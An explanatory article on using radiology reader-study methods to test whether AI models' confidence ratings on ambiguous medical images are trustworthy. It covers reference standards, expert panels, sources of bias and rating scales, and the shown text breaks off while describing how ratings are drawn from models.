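# Evaluating AI confidence on ambiguous images with the methods of diagnostic reader studies

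## What reader studies are and why some images have no agreed answer

A reader study is an experiment that measures how well people or machines interpret images. Several readers, usually radiologists, look at the same set of images without seeing one another's answers. Each gives a decision and a rating of how sure they are, and the researchers compare these with the best available evidence of what was really there. Radiologists have used reader studies since the mid-twentieth century, at first to compare imaging techniques and more recently to test software. The same method can test whether an AI model's stated confidence is trustworthy, including on images that qualified people disagree about.

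### A vote of three to two

When five radiologists independently read the same chest X-ray, three may say that the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly) and two that it is not. Such splits are common. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Health Care, each labelled by five radiologists. On cardiomegaly, the radiologists split three to two on 142 images, with about 72 of those leaning towards yes. They were unanimous on 162, but agreed that the heart was enlarged on only about six of those. A majority vote would label roughly 151 images positive, nearly half of them by a margin of one vote.

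If an AI model answers "Yes, 95% sure" for such an image, its confidence seems too high when two experts in five disagree. An answer of "60%" matches the vote, but it could mean the chance that the patient's heart is enlarged, which a more informative scan might settle, or the chance that the next radiologist would say yes. Suppose the model gives 60% to each of the 72 images with three yes votes. If the majority vote counts as the truth, all 72 are positive and the model's confidence was much too low. If the test is another radiologist's opinion, 60% looks about right, because three radiologists who had no part in the original labels matched the majority on 66% of the split cardiomegaly images, on average, and on about 63% of split images across all findings.

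A single image is also not enough to judge the model. If the heart turns out to be enlarged, that result is consistent with both a stated 60% and a stated 90%. Finding out whether the ratings mean what they appear to mean requires many cases, each with a rating and a defensible answer to compare it with.

### Who takes part and what they record

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, describes the usual design. A group of clinicians reads a set of cases under two or more conditions, such as with and without the software. In a fully crossed study every reader reads every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the typical size as 4 to 10 radiologists,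 with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. Researchers commonly take the cases from archives and include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, because a field trial of a rare condition would need an enormous number of patients.

For each case, a reader makes a practical decision, such as whether to call the patient back for more tests, and gives a graded rating, perhaps on a 7-point or 100-point scale. The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity (defined below) to come from the explicit decision, not from a cut-off that the analyst later applies to the ratings. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, published in March 2026, every reader gave a continuous score and a yes-or-no recall decision for every case, and pathology supplied the correct answers.

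In most of these studies, the software assists a human reader. To test a model's own confidence, researchers give the model the same cases a reader would get and score its answers and ratings as they would a radiologist's. When experts' opinions supply the correct answers, the FDA advises against including those experts among the readers being tested. They would otherwise be scored partly against their own opinions.

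### The basic terms

The numbers in the table come from an invented study of 100 chest X-rays, 40 of them positive for an enlarged heart.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A person or model that interprets an image and gives an answer or rating | Six radiologists and one AI model make seven readers |
| Case | One item to interpret, usually one patient's image or set of images | 100 patients with two views each make 100 cases, not 200 |
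| Reference standard | The best available procedure for deciding the correct answer, which can itself be wrong | It labels 40 cases positive and 60 negative; an error rate of 2% would mean two wrong labels |
| Expert panel | The readers whose judgments form the reference standard, as distinct from the readers under test | Five other radiologists vote, and three votes make a case positive |
| Sensitivity | The share of positive cases that a reader calls positive | 36 of 40, or 90% |
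| Specificity | The share of negative cases that a reader calls negative | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| Threshold | The rating at which a reader starts to call cases positive | Moving it from 50 to 80 on a 100-point scale cuts sensitivity to 28 of 40 (70%) and lifts specificity to 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Discrimination | How well the ratings separate positive cases from negative ones | Of the 2,400 possible pairs of one positive and one negative case, the positive has the higher rating in 2,160, or 90% |
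| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out true | Of ten cases that the reader rates at 80%, eight are positive |

A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If it assigns 60% to every positive case and 55% to every negative one, it separates the two groups perfectly, but its numbers are badly wrong as probabilities. A model that assigns 40% to all 100 cases, of which 40 are positive, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another.

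The chance that a positive call is correct also depends on how common the condition is. Krupinski's *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2017) gives the example of a jungle guide who spots poisonous frogs with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half of 1,000 frogs are poisonous, her warnings are right 83% of the time (475 of 575). If only a quarter are poisonous, they are right 61% of the time (238 of 388), although her skill is unchanged. For the same reason, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on a study set where disease is common may be overconfident in a clinic where disease is rare.

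### From radar to tuberculosis screening

Treating threshold and discrimination separately goes back to radar. Operators in the Second World War had to decide whether a blip was a German bomber, a friendly plane or noise. The National Academies' *ROC Analysis* likens this task to finding abnormal tissue against a complicated background. An operator who reports every faint blip catches more bombers than a cautious colleague but also raises more false alarms, even if the two can tell planes from noise equally well. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of such decisions, led in the early 1950s to the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between hits and false alarms at every threshold.

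Soon after the Second World War, researchers compared four X-ray techniques for tuberculosis screening, expecting to find the best one. Krupinski recounts that they could not identify one because readers differed so much from one another and from their own earlier readings. Until then, people had presumed that all radiologists would see the same features in an image and reach the same diagnosis. The radiologist L. H. Garland measured the disagreement. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026) traces his work on the subject to the late 1940s. In his study of 5,000 chest X-rays, which *Let us talk about mistakes* dates to 1959, readers disagreed with each other in 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in 21%.

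Lee Lusted brought ROC analysis into medicine in the 1960s. It helped account for some readers being more willing than others to call an image abnormal, but plotting an ROC curve still requires a correct answer for every case. Where no definitive test exists, researchers often use a panel of experts, and the panel may split three to two.

### Why readers disagree

Garland's 30% is a discrepancy rate, not an error rate. Burti and colleagues define a discrepancy as a disagreement between readings and an error as a reading that an appropriate reference standard shows to be wrong. Discrepancies have several causes, which need different remedies.

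Sometimes the image does not contain the answer. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (September 2026) paired 1,707 chest X-ray examinations with CT scans, with a median gap of one day between the two. CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, and 1,592 of them (44.6%) were not apparent on the X-ray even to reviewers who were checking for them. A few may have developed between the two scans, but such a short gap can hardly explain most of them. An invisible abnormality doesn't necessarily make readers disagree, since they can all wrongly conclude that the lungs are clear. Readers disagree when the image gives only a hint of an abnormality, such as a heart shadow of borderline size.

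In other cases the evidence is there and the reader gets it wrong. Burti and colleagues separate perceptual errors, where the reader never notices a visible abnormality, from cognitive errors, where the reader notices it but misinterprets it. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a 1981 study of earlier chest X-rays from patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, in which 40% of the readings had missed a visible lesion. Hindsight inflates such numbers. In a 1993 study of old mammograms from women with newly diagnosed breast cancer, reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% when they read blind and in 75% when they knew about the later diagnosis. Some apparent oversights therefore occurred because the images showed too little at the time for a reader to recognize the disease.

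Readers may also use the same word for different things. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) gathered readings of 22,712 images from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with 2 to 36 independent readings per image. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) but only 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", a catch-all for abnormalities of the lung's lining. Rarity does not explain the low scores, because fractures were also rare and scored 0.70. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear label definitions are the main source of disagreement. The pattern across findings suggests this, but they did not test it by changing a definition. The clearest example is "pleural other". Radiologists tended to name the particular abnormality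 instead, such as thickening or plaques, so two of them could see the same thing and still count as disagreeing.

The rate of pneumonia that readers find on children's chest X-rays can depend heavily on how they define it. *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* describes a large study in Pakistan that found pneumonia on the X-rays of 14% of children with a non-severe form of the illness. Only 1% had lobar consolidation, the solid-looking patch most people would picture. The other 13% had "interstitial parenchymal changes", a vaguer category. A reader who counts only lobar consolidation would report a very different rate from one who counts both, even if neither overlooked anything.

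The design of a study also affects agreement. Sharma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for cardiomegaly. The vote counts that Elangovan and colleagues give for their 500 images work out to a kappa of about 0.25. The two studies used different images, readers and ways of recording answers, with Sharma and colleagues extracting their labels from spoken reasoning. The published figures are not enough to tell which difference matters most, so it is risky to call any finding "easy" or "contested" without saying who read the images and under what instructions.

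Finally, readers can see the same thing and mean the same thing by it, but need different levels of suspicion before they act. Krupinski notes that radiologists readily report small lesions on mammograms because a biopsy is fairly safe, but may hold back on a lung nodule under 5 mm on chest CT because a biopsy could puncture the lung. Experience also affects what they report. Radiologists who move to Arizona at first report nearly every white spot on the lung as cancer, until they learn to recognise Valley Fever, a fungal infection common there.

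### What more experts can and cannot cure

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) divides doubt about the correct answer into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from having few or fallible experts, and more experts, better training or a better labelling tool can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty, or inherent ambiguity, comes from the limits of the image and remains however many people look at it.

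A majority vote corrects occasional errors well. If five readers each err on 10% of clear cases, and err independently, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. The vote is less informative when radiologists disagree about the image itself. If 80% of all radiologists would say yes, five drawn at random will return exactly three yes votes about one time in five, so a split vote can come from a fairly clear case. If only 60% would say yes, a panel of five will return a majority for "no" about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15%. The larger panel gives a steadier estimate of the 60%, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement among radiologists.

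The calculation about slips assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but radiologists who trained in the same way may make the same mistakes. Burti and colleagues warn that two readers can agree because they share an incorrect interpretation. Adding similar experts would then only make a wrong answer look more certain.

Adding experts does not resolve an unclear definition, because they also interpret it in different ways. A written definition helps more. Stutz and colleagues count disputed categories as part of inherent uncertainty, but it is useful to separate them from cases where the image lacks a needed detail. Rewording the question can fix a bad category, whereas a missing detail requires another test, such as CT. If readers use different thresholds, it helps to agree on a point for action or to collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

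All of these causes can produce the same vote. Stutz and colleagues stress that it is hard to tell from disagreement alone whether the image or the labelling is responsible. Having more labels per image helps a little. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, they found 178 pictures on which people still tended to disagree, and with so many labels they judged the pictures themselves the likely cause. Five votes on a chest X-ray are too few to support that inference, yet the right confidence for a model depends on the cause of the disagreement. Its confidence should be near the middle if the heart is on the border of normal size, but high if two of the five radiologists simply overlooked something.

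### The order of work

Anyone running such a study first chooses the reference standard and, if the standard requires one, an expert panel. They then collect decisions and confidence ratings from human readers and the model on the same cases, compute discrimination and calibration, and work out how far the results would hold for new readers and new cases. For contested cases, they also need a scoring method that accounts for the split among experts, and a separate check that the model is less confident where experts disagree. Finally, they test what people do when they see the model's confidence, and decide which cases, if any, the model may handle alone.

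## Choosing and building the reference standard

The reference standard determines which of a model's answers count as correct, so researchers have to choose it before they collect any ratings. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) calls for a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a substitute that closely tracks the patient's outcome. Researchers who have neither should report only agreement and avoid terms such as "accuracy" and "sensitivity". Friends of Cancer Research's *SABCS Poster Digital PATH Project Findings* took this approach with ten AI models for breast pathology, measuring how well pairs of models agreed without treating any answer as correct. Such a comparison cannot show whether a model's confidence is justified, because two models can agree on a wrong answer with high confidence.

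### What a confidence rating means under each standard

Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and answers "lung nodule, 90% sure". Five radiologists read the same image, and two of them report a nodule. After discussion, all five agree there is one. A CT scan the next day also shows a nodule, and a biopsy finds it is benign.

| Reference standard | Result for this patient | What a 90% rating should mean | Main weakness |
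|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No nodule | Nine in ten images with this rating get a majority for "nodule" | It repeats any mistake that most readers make |
| Adjudication (discussion, or a ruling by a senior expert) | Nodule | Nine in ten end with a ruling of "nodule" | It depends on who takes part |
| A second, better test | Nodule | CT shows a nodule in nine of ten patients | Patients who have the test may not be typical |
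| Biopsy or later outcome | No cancer | Nine in ten patients have cancer | It is slow, and doctors biopsy only suspicious cases |
| The share of experts who say yes | 40% | Nine in ten qualified readers would say "nodule" | It measures opinion and needs many readers |

The model's answer is correct and its high rating looks deserved if the reference is CT or the panel's consensus, but the answer is a confident mistake if the reference is the vote. The biopsy can't be used to score the answer, because the model reported a nodule, not a cancer. Researchers therefore need to ask the model a question that can be answered from their reference.

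A biopsy or later outcome comes closest to what matters to the patient. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, scored one commercial program on 5,722 chest X-rays against two references. The program flagged 54.5% of the images on which radiologists had reported a suspicious nodule, and 60.9% of the images from patients whom a hospital team diagnosed with lung cancer. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be chance, but the two figures measure different things. In 17 of the 92 patients with cancer, a chest radiologist re-examining the X-ray could not see the tumour. Excluding those patients raised the program's sensitivity to 68.0%. A later comparison of seven AI systems, described in EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, counted only cancers with a visible tumour.

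Leaving out invisible tumours makes sense in a test of how well a model reads images, but it can distort a test of confidence. If 2 of 100 patients with clear-looking X-rays have an invisible tumour, a model that gives each of the 100 a 2% risk is well calibrated, even though it doesn't single out either patient. If the researchers remove those two patients, a model that gives everyone a 0% risk looks better calibrated.

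A second test such as CT gives an answer sooner than waiting for the patient's outcome, and it works for conditions that nobody would biopsy. Where no single test is good enough, researchers sometimes combine several by a fixed rule. *Concerns about composite reference standards* warns that adding tests can make the combination less accurate. For example, if four independent tests each wrongly flag 10% of healthy people, a rule that counts anyone with at least one positive result as ill will mislabel 34% of healthy people.

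Using the share of experts who say yes as the reference standard avoids forcing a split panel into one answer, although estimating that share from a handful of votes takes a statistical model. The share suits a rating meant to predict the next radiologist's answer, but not one meant to describe the patient, because it would be 0% if every expert missed a faint fracture.

### Voting and discussion compared

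Majority voting is faster than discussion but can miss cases that discussion finds. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two methods on retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists graded each image alone, then discussed every image on which they had differed until they agreed. Measured against the agreed grades, each specialist working alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote found 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion. The same three people supplied both the votes and the final grades, and no outside test confirmed that those grades were correct.

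Most of the changes were probably real corrections, judging by the reasons for them. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images. When their majority differed from the specialists' consensus, the two most common causes were mistakes that a colleague can point out. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) accounted for 36% of the differences, and artefacts such as dust on the lens accounted for 20%.

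The choice of reference also changed what Krause and colleagues could learn about their AI model. Sharper images seemed to improve its detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote, but its AUC (the chance that it rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one) rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades. A model that confidently detects a real microaneurysm will look overconfident if most of the voters missed it. However, the developers had tuned the model on images graded by the same adjudication procedure, so it may have learned some of the specialists' conventions.

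Discussion helps more with some findings than others. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Each panel voted, then discussed its disagreements in writing. The table gives the agreement between the two panels as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement.

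| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority votes | "Yes" if any reader says yes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

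The best rule depends on why readers disagree. Readers disagree about fractures because some overlook the break, so one "yes" is usually enough to count a fracture as present. Discussion of fractures almost always ended in "present". With airspace opacity (a hazy patch in the lung), everyone sees the patch but interprets it differently, and counting a single "yes" does no better than using one reader. Agreement on nodules was slightly worse with discussion than with voting, because one panel chose "hedge" more often and the analysis counted hedges as "present".

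These figures measure whether a second panel would reach the same answer, not whether the answer is right. They also show that consensus within a panel does not guarantee agreement between panels. After discussion, each panel had a single label for nearly every image, yet on nodules the two sets of labels agreed only weakly. A researcher who had used only one panel could not have detected this from its labels.

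Having a senior expert break ties is quicker than a discussion, but it lets one person decide the answer on every contested case. A study of the model's confidence on those cases would then mostly measure how well the model predicts that expert's judgments.

### Building an expert panel

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues) reviewed 318 studies that used expert panels. Panels most often had three members. In 21% of the studies, the reviewers could not tell how the panel reached its decisions, and only 5% of the studies recorded how sure the experts were. Similarly, *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms* (Duncan, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) found that 37% of the studies it reviewed on chest X-ray AI for lung cancer did not fully report their reference standard.

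Panel members should have more relevant expertise than the readers under test, or better information, because otherwise there is little reason to side with the panel when a reader disagrees with it. Panel members also need a written definition of each finding, and a trial run on a few dozen cases to check that they apply it the same way. Krause and colleagues discovered partway through that, when grading diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, some of their specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol said one. The researchers had to leave the specialists' independent grades for that condition out of their analysis. By the end, the specialists said they were grading more precisely than they would in everyday practice, so a competent clinician may look worse against such a panel than colleagues would judge them to be.

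In simulations, giving an expert panel better tests improved accuracy more than adding members did. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated panels of 2, 3 and 10 experts who judged patients from four imperfect tests. The average error in the estimated sensitivity of a new test was the same at all three panel sizes. When the new test's true sensitivity was 80%, panels using tests with 70% sensitivity and specificity estimated it at between 48.5% and 73.4%. When the panels' tests had 80% sensitivity and specificity, the range was 60.1% to 77.4%.

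In that simulation, most of the estimates came out too low because the new test's mistakes were unrelated to the panel's. But an AI model and a panel reading the same X-ray can both wrongly label the same shadow as a nodule. The shared mistake then counts as a correct answer and raises the model's measured accuracy.

A larger panel is still useful for contested cases because it gives a steadier estimate of how divided the experts are. A study that can't have many readers for every case could use five for all of them and bring in a larger group for the split cases and a random sample of the unanimous ones. The random sample matters because a unanimous panel can still be wrong, and ordinary adjudication covers only the split cases.

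Each expert should read the images alone and record an answer before any discussion. Duggan and colleagues kept the radiologists anonymous to one another and changed the order in which they commented, to reduce the influence of senior or outspoken colleagues. The radiologists resolved 88% of disagreements within two rounds.

The panel should not see the model's output or the answers of the readers under test. Imaging researchers could copy the procedure in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition. Six experts formed two panels, and each panel judged a share of the patients from written summaries that left out the results of nearly all the tests under study. Both panels judged twenty of the patients, so the researchers could measure how much the diagnosis depended on the panel.

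How much the panel should see beyond the image depends on the claim being tested. Experts who see only the X-ray can judge what it shows. Adding the patient's history, later scans and follow-up lets them judge what the patient had, but they will then sometimes report disease that no one could have found on the original image. A study can collect both judgments by asking the experts to answer from the image alone, locking those answers, and then showing them the rest and asking again. When most experts change their answers in the same direction, the image probably lacked the evidence.

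Finally, the researchers should keep each expert's answers and confidence from before and after the discussion. A final label of "yes" doesn't show whether the first vote was five to nothing or three to two. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* used simulations to show that forcing a panel to give a yes-or-no answer can also distort the accuracy estimates.

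### A different panel can give a different score

Shamshoian and colleagues (2026), in *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, tested an AI program that scores breast tumours for HER2, a protein that guides the choice of treatment. Pathologists grade it from a stained slide as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. Twenty pathologists scored 200 cases with and without the program, and a separate panel of five experts supplied the reference scores. The program's measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". Disagreement among pathologists may explain this. The earlier version of the paper, *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, reports that on a significant fraction of the cases, fewer than 70% of pathologists agreed.

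In an invented example, 20 of 100 slides lie on the border between 0 and 1+. A model scores all 20 as 1+, with 90% confidence, and gets 76 of the other 80 right. If most of the panel tends to call faint staining 1+, the model's accuracy is 96%. If most of the panel tends to call it 0, the same scores on the same slides give an accuracy of 76%, and the 20 confident scores count as mistakes.

Researchers who have kept the individual answers can check for this with little extra work. Five experts can form ten different panels of three, and scoring the model against each panel gives a range of results. If the model looks well calibrated against some panels and overconfident against others, the study cannot support a firm conclusion about its confidence. A narrow range is only partly reassuring, since five experts from one hospital may share that hospital's habits.

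### How the reference can favour or penalise a model

Verification bias arises when only some patients get the definitive test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, radiologists flag 40 of those 50, and the hospital biopsies only flagged patients. The records then contain 40 cancers, all of which the radiologists caught, so their sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 80%. A model that gives a 90% rating to eight of the ten missed cancers appears to have raised eight confident false alarms. The warning sign is a group of patients labelled "negative" who never had the definitive test.

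In the study by Maiter and colleagues, doctors did not see the program's output, so the program's findings could not lead to a CT scan. The program raised 943 apparent false alarms, and the radiologist had reported something suspicious in only 7.8% of them. The researchers followed the records for at least six months, which would miss a slow-growing cancer in someone nobody had investigated. The resulting bias is probably small here, because in 69.9% of the false alarms the program had marked normal anatomy.

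The remedy is to look for disease among the patients who seemed healthy. NICE's *Approach to evidence generation*, a plan from the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, proposes follow-up CT for patients with abnormal X-rays, to show how many of the abnormal findings are real, and a separate count of cancers missed among patients not sent for CT. *Symptom checkers*, a review of a different kind of diagnostic software, suggests investigating either everyone or a random subset of the people rated low priority. If the subset is one in ten, each case found in it counts as ten.

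Incorporation bias arises when the reading under test helps to set the reference. If a tested reader also sits on the five-person panel, that reader's vote decides the reference whenever the other four split two to two, so the reader is always scored as correct on these contested cases. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 18% of studies gave the panel the result of the test they were evaluating. The extra information may help the panel reach a better diagnosis, but Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding it because nobody can predict whether this benefit will outweigh the bias. Researchers can detect the bias by having some of the experts read a sample of cases without the result. If the model scores noticeably better against the experts who saw the result, its answers have influenced the reference.

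In discrepant resolution, researchers compare the model with the panel, send the disagreements to a senior expert, and correct the reference wherever the expert sides with the model. This can raise the model's score but never lower it, because the expert reviews only cases already counted as model errors. Suppose the model agrees with the panel on 180 of 200 cases and the expert sides with the model on 8 of the other 20. The model's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. But if the model and the panel were both wrong on six of the 180 cases the expert never reviewed, its true accuracy is 91%. Adjudication avoids this bias if researchers choose the cases by disagreement within the panel, before anyone has seen the model's answers.

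An AI system that is not under test can also influence a panel's labels. In *Fully automated artificial intelligence solution*, pathologists scoring HER2 agreed with one another 75.0% of the time on their own and 83.7% with AI assistance. *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* also found that agreement rose. The AI may have corrected some errors, but part of the increase could come from readers following the same suggestion. But in the small study *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence*, pathologists' agreement with the consensus scores fell from a kappa of 0.85–0.88 to 0.61–0.71 after they viewed the AI's results. Average agreement can also hide changes in individual labels. In Olayinka (2026), *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, average agreement barely differed between labelling with and without AI suggestions,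 though about one in five paired labels switched between agreeing and disagreeing with a separate AI.

The main danger for a study of confidence is that disagreement among experts disappears from the record. If five experts who would have split three to two all follow an AI suggestion, the record shows unanimous agreement, and a model's high confidence looks justified. Researchers who take labels from hospital archives should therefore find out whether the radiologists were using AI software when they wrote their reports.

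### Leaving out the contested cases

Excluding cases on which experts disagree can leave an AI's accuracy on the full set uncertain. *Fully automated artificial intelligence solution* began with 120 slides and kept the 92 on which at least four of five breast pathologists agreed. The AI matched the panel on 92.1% of those. If the other 28 had definitive answers, the AI's accuracy on all 120 could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%, depending on how many of the 28 it got right.

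Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against such exclusions, because removing the hardest cases makes a test look more accurate than it is. The exclusions distort a study of confidence even more. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on every case and is right on 76 of 80 clear cases and 12 of 20 contested ones. On the clear cases alone, it is perfectly calibrated. Only the 20 excluded cases would show that its confidence stays at 95% when its accuracy falls to 60%.

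*Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts findings from the text of chest X-ray reports. Six radiologists independently labelled 450 reports, with at least four votes deciding each label. The researchers excluded uncertain labels because, in practice, doubt leads to further investigation and not to a definite diagnosis. That is defensible for a tool that has to recognise whether a report records a fracture or its absence, but it would be a poor reason in a test of confidence, which should measure, among other things, whether the model can identify when further investigation is needed.

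Zhang and colleagues also say their reference preserves the natural variation between radiologists, who did not have to reach a consensus. Only the separate votes preserve it, because the final label is the same whether the vote was four to two or six to zero.

Excluded cases may also differ medically from the rest. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, assembled IMA++, a dataset of 2,394 close-up photographs of skin lesions, each outlined by two to five annotators. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is 1 when two outlines enclose the same area and 0 when they do not overlap. The score averaged 0.791 for benign lesions and 0.753 for malignant ones. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.22 within each group, so disagreement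 is a poor guide to whether any one patient's lesion is malignant. Across a whole dataset, however, dropping the images with the least agreement would tend to remove a larger share of the malignant lesions than of the benign ones.

The disagreement seems to come partly from the lesions themselves. Abhishek and colleagues trained models to predict the agreement score from the photograph alone, and the best were off by about 0.11 on average. Training models to predict agreement alongside the diagnosis also improved their diagnostic accuracy, by 4.2% on average across five datasets. These findings concern disagreement about where a lesion's border runs, not about whether it is cancer, and most of the images had only two outlines. They still give a reason to keep contested cases in the study and to report the model's performance on them separately, alongside its performance on the full set.

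## Collecting confidence ratings from readers and from models

Once the reference standard is settled, researchers collect a decision and a rating from every reader, human or model, on every case. They can compare the ratings only if all the readers answered the same question, and a question about "confidence" can mean two different things.

### How likely is the condition, and how sure is the reader?

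Suppose a radiologist looks at a child's wrist X-ray, answers "no fracture" and writes down 90. The 90 contradicts her answer if she was asked how likely a fracture is, but it means she thinks a fracture is very unlikely if she was asked how sure she is of her answer.

For a yes-or-no question, a signed score converts confidence in the answer into a probability of the condition. Write the confidence as a fraction, *c*:

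- if the answer is "yes", the signed score is *c*
- if the answer is "no", the signed score is 1 − *c*

A yes-or-no answer and its confidence rating can be combined into one score, so that "yes, 90% sure" becomes 0.90 and "no, 90% sure" becomes 0.10. These scores order the cases from "certainly absent" to "certainly present", as an ROC curve requires. The reader's confidence in the answer is the larger of the score and 1 minus the score, so 0.10 and 0.90 both mean "90% sure". This assumes the reader says yes whenever the condition seems more likely than not. Such a reader is never less than 50% sure, so an answer like "no, 10% sure" suggests that the reader rated how likely the condition is instead of how likely the answer is to be right.

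The conversion doesn't work for decisions about what to do next. A radiologist may be 95% sure that she should recall a patient for more tests but think the chance of cancer is only 10%. The formula would turn her 95% into a very high probability of cancer. The conversion also doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers. If a model's confidence in pneumonia is 60%, the remaining 40% could all belong to one other diagnosis or be spread across ten.

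The simplest way round these problems is to ask everyone for the probability of one named finding and to record the decision separately.

### Rating scales for people

| Scale | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical categories, such as BI-RADS for breast images | Radiologists use them every day | The categories may not run in order of suspicion |
| Five points, from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant" | Quick, and clearly ordered | The words have no fixed probability, so they can't test calibration |
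| 0 to 100 | Fine-grained, and can serve as a probability | Unfamiliar, and readers use it in different ways |

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) explains a problem with using BI-RADS categories as confidence ratings. Category 1 means that the radiologist saw no abnormality and category 2 means a benign one, so a 2 implies no more suspicion of cancer than a 1. Merging the two categories before the analysis would fix this particular problem.

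A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but readers often leave most of it unused. Mallett and colleagues cite a review of several studies of clear-cut abnormalities in which, with a few exceptions, more than 90% of ratings were above 89 or below 11. They also cite a researcher who asked radiologists to define "high confidence" and got ten different answers, including that the image quality was good and that the finding was familiar. Some researchers have suggested training readers to spread their ratings out. Mallett and colleagues object that this makes the statistics easier but makes the readers less like radiologists at work.

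It is better for the question to define what the rating means. For example, "Of 100 patients with scans like this one, how many would have a polyp?" leaves less to interpret than "How confident are you?"

### The CT colonography study

Mallett and colleagues found these problems in their own data. Ten radiologists had each read CT scans of the bowel from 107 patients twice, two months apart, once with software that marks possible polyps and once without. A panel that also had the colonoscopy reports judged that 60 patients had polyps and 47 did not. The radiologists were to score each suspicious spot from 1 to 100, using 25 or more for a polyp and 1 to 24 for something that probably wasn't. A patient's score was the highest score given to any spot.

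The radiologists scored almost only the spots they believed were polyps, because a normal bowel has many small irregularities and rating them all was impractical. When a radiologist gave no score, the statistician entered a zero, and zero became the most common score for every reader in the analysis. The other scores formed a separate cluster higher on the scale. As a result, only 15% to 47% of the patients influenced the shape of a reader's ROC curve.

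The AUC depended on how the analysts calculated it. For one radiologist, comparing pairs of patients directly gave 0.737, while two programs that fit a smooth curve gave 0.922 and 0.952. Published comparisons of two tests typically find an AUC difference of about 0.07, far less than the gap here between pairwise comparison and curve fitting.

A few false alarms also had a large effect on the AUC. One radiologist raised only two, with scores of 40 and 50, and had an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers changed both scores to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96. More confidence in a false alarm should lower the AUC or leave it unchanged, so the increase came from the curve fitting.

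For three of the five radiologists in the article, sensitivity rose by 13 to 22 percentage points with the software and specificity fell by 4 to 15, but the AUC fell too. Mallett and colleagues chose these five because they showed the problems most clearly, so other readers may have had milder ones. Defenders of the AUC would also argue that the software may only have made the radiologists more willing to report a polyp. The missing scores are still a design flaw, which studies can easily avoid by asking for a rating of every patient, including those who look normal.

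### Four ways to get a rating from a model

An ordinary image classifier computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into class probabilities, which add up to 1. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes a reply, assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and these can be converted into a similar rating. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 as the first word and "no" has 0.08, the rating for "yes" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90.

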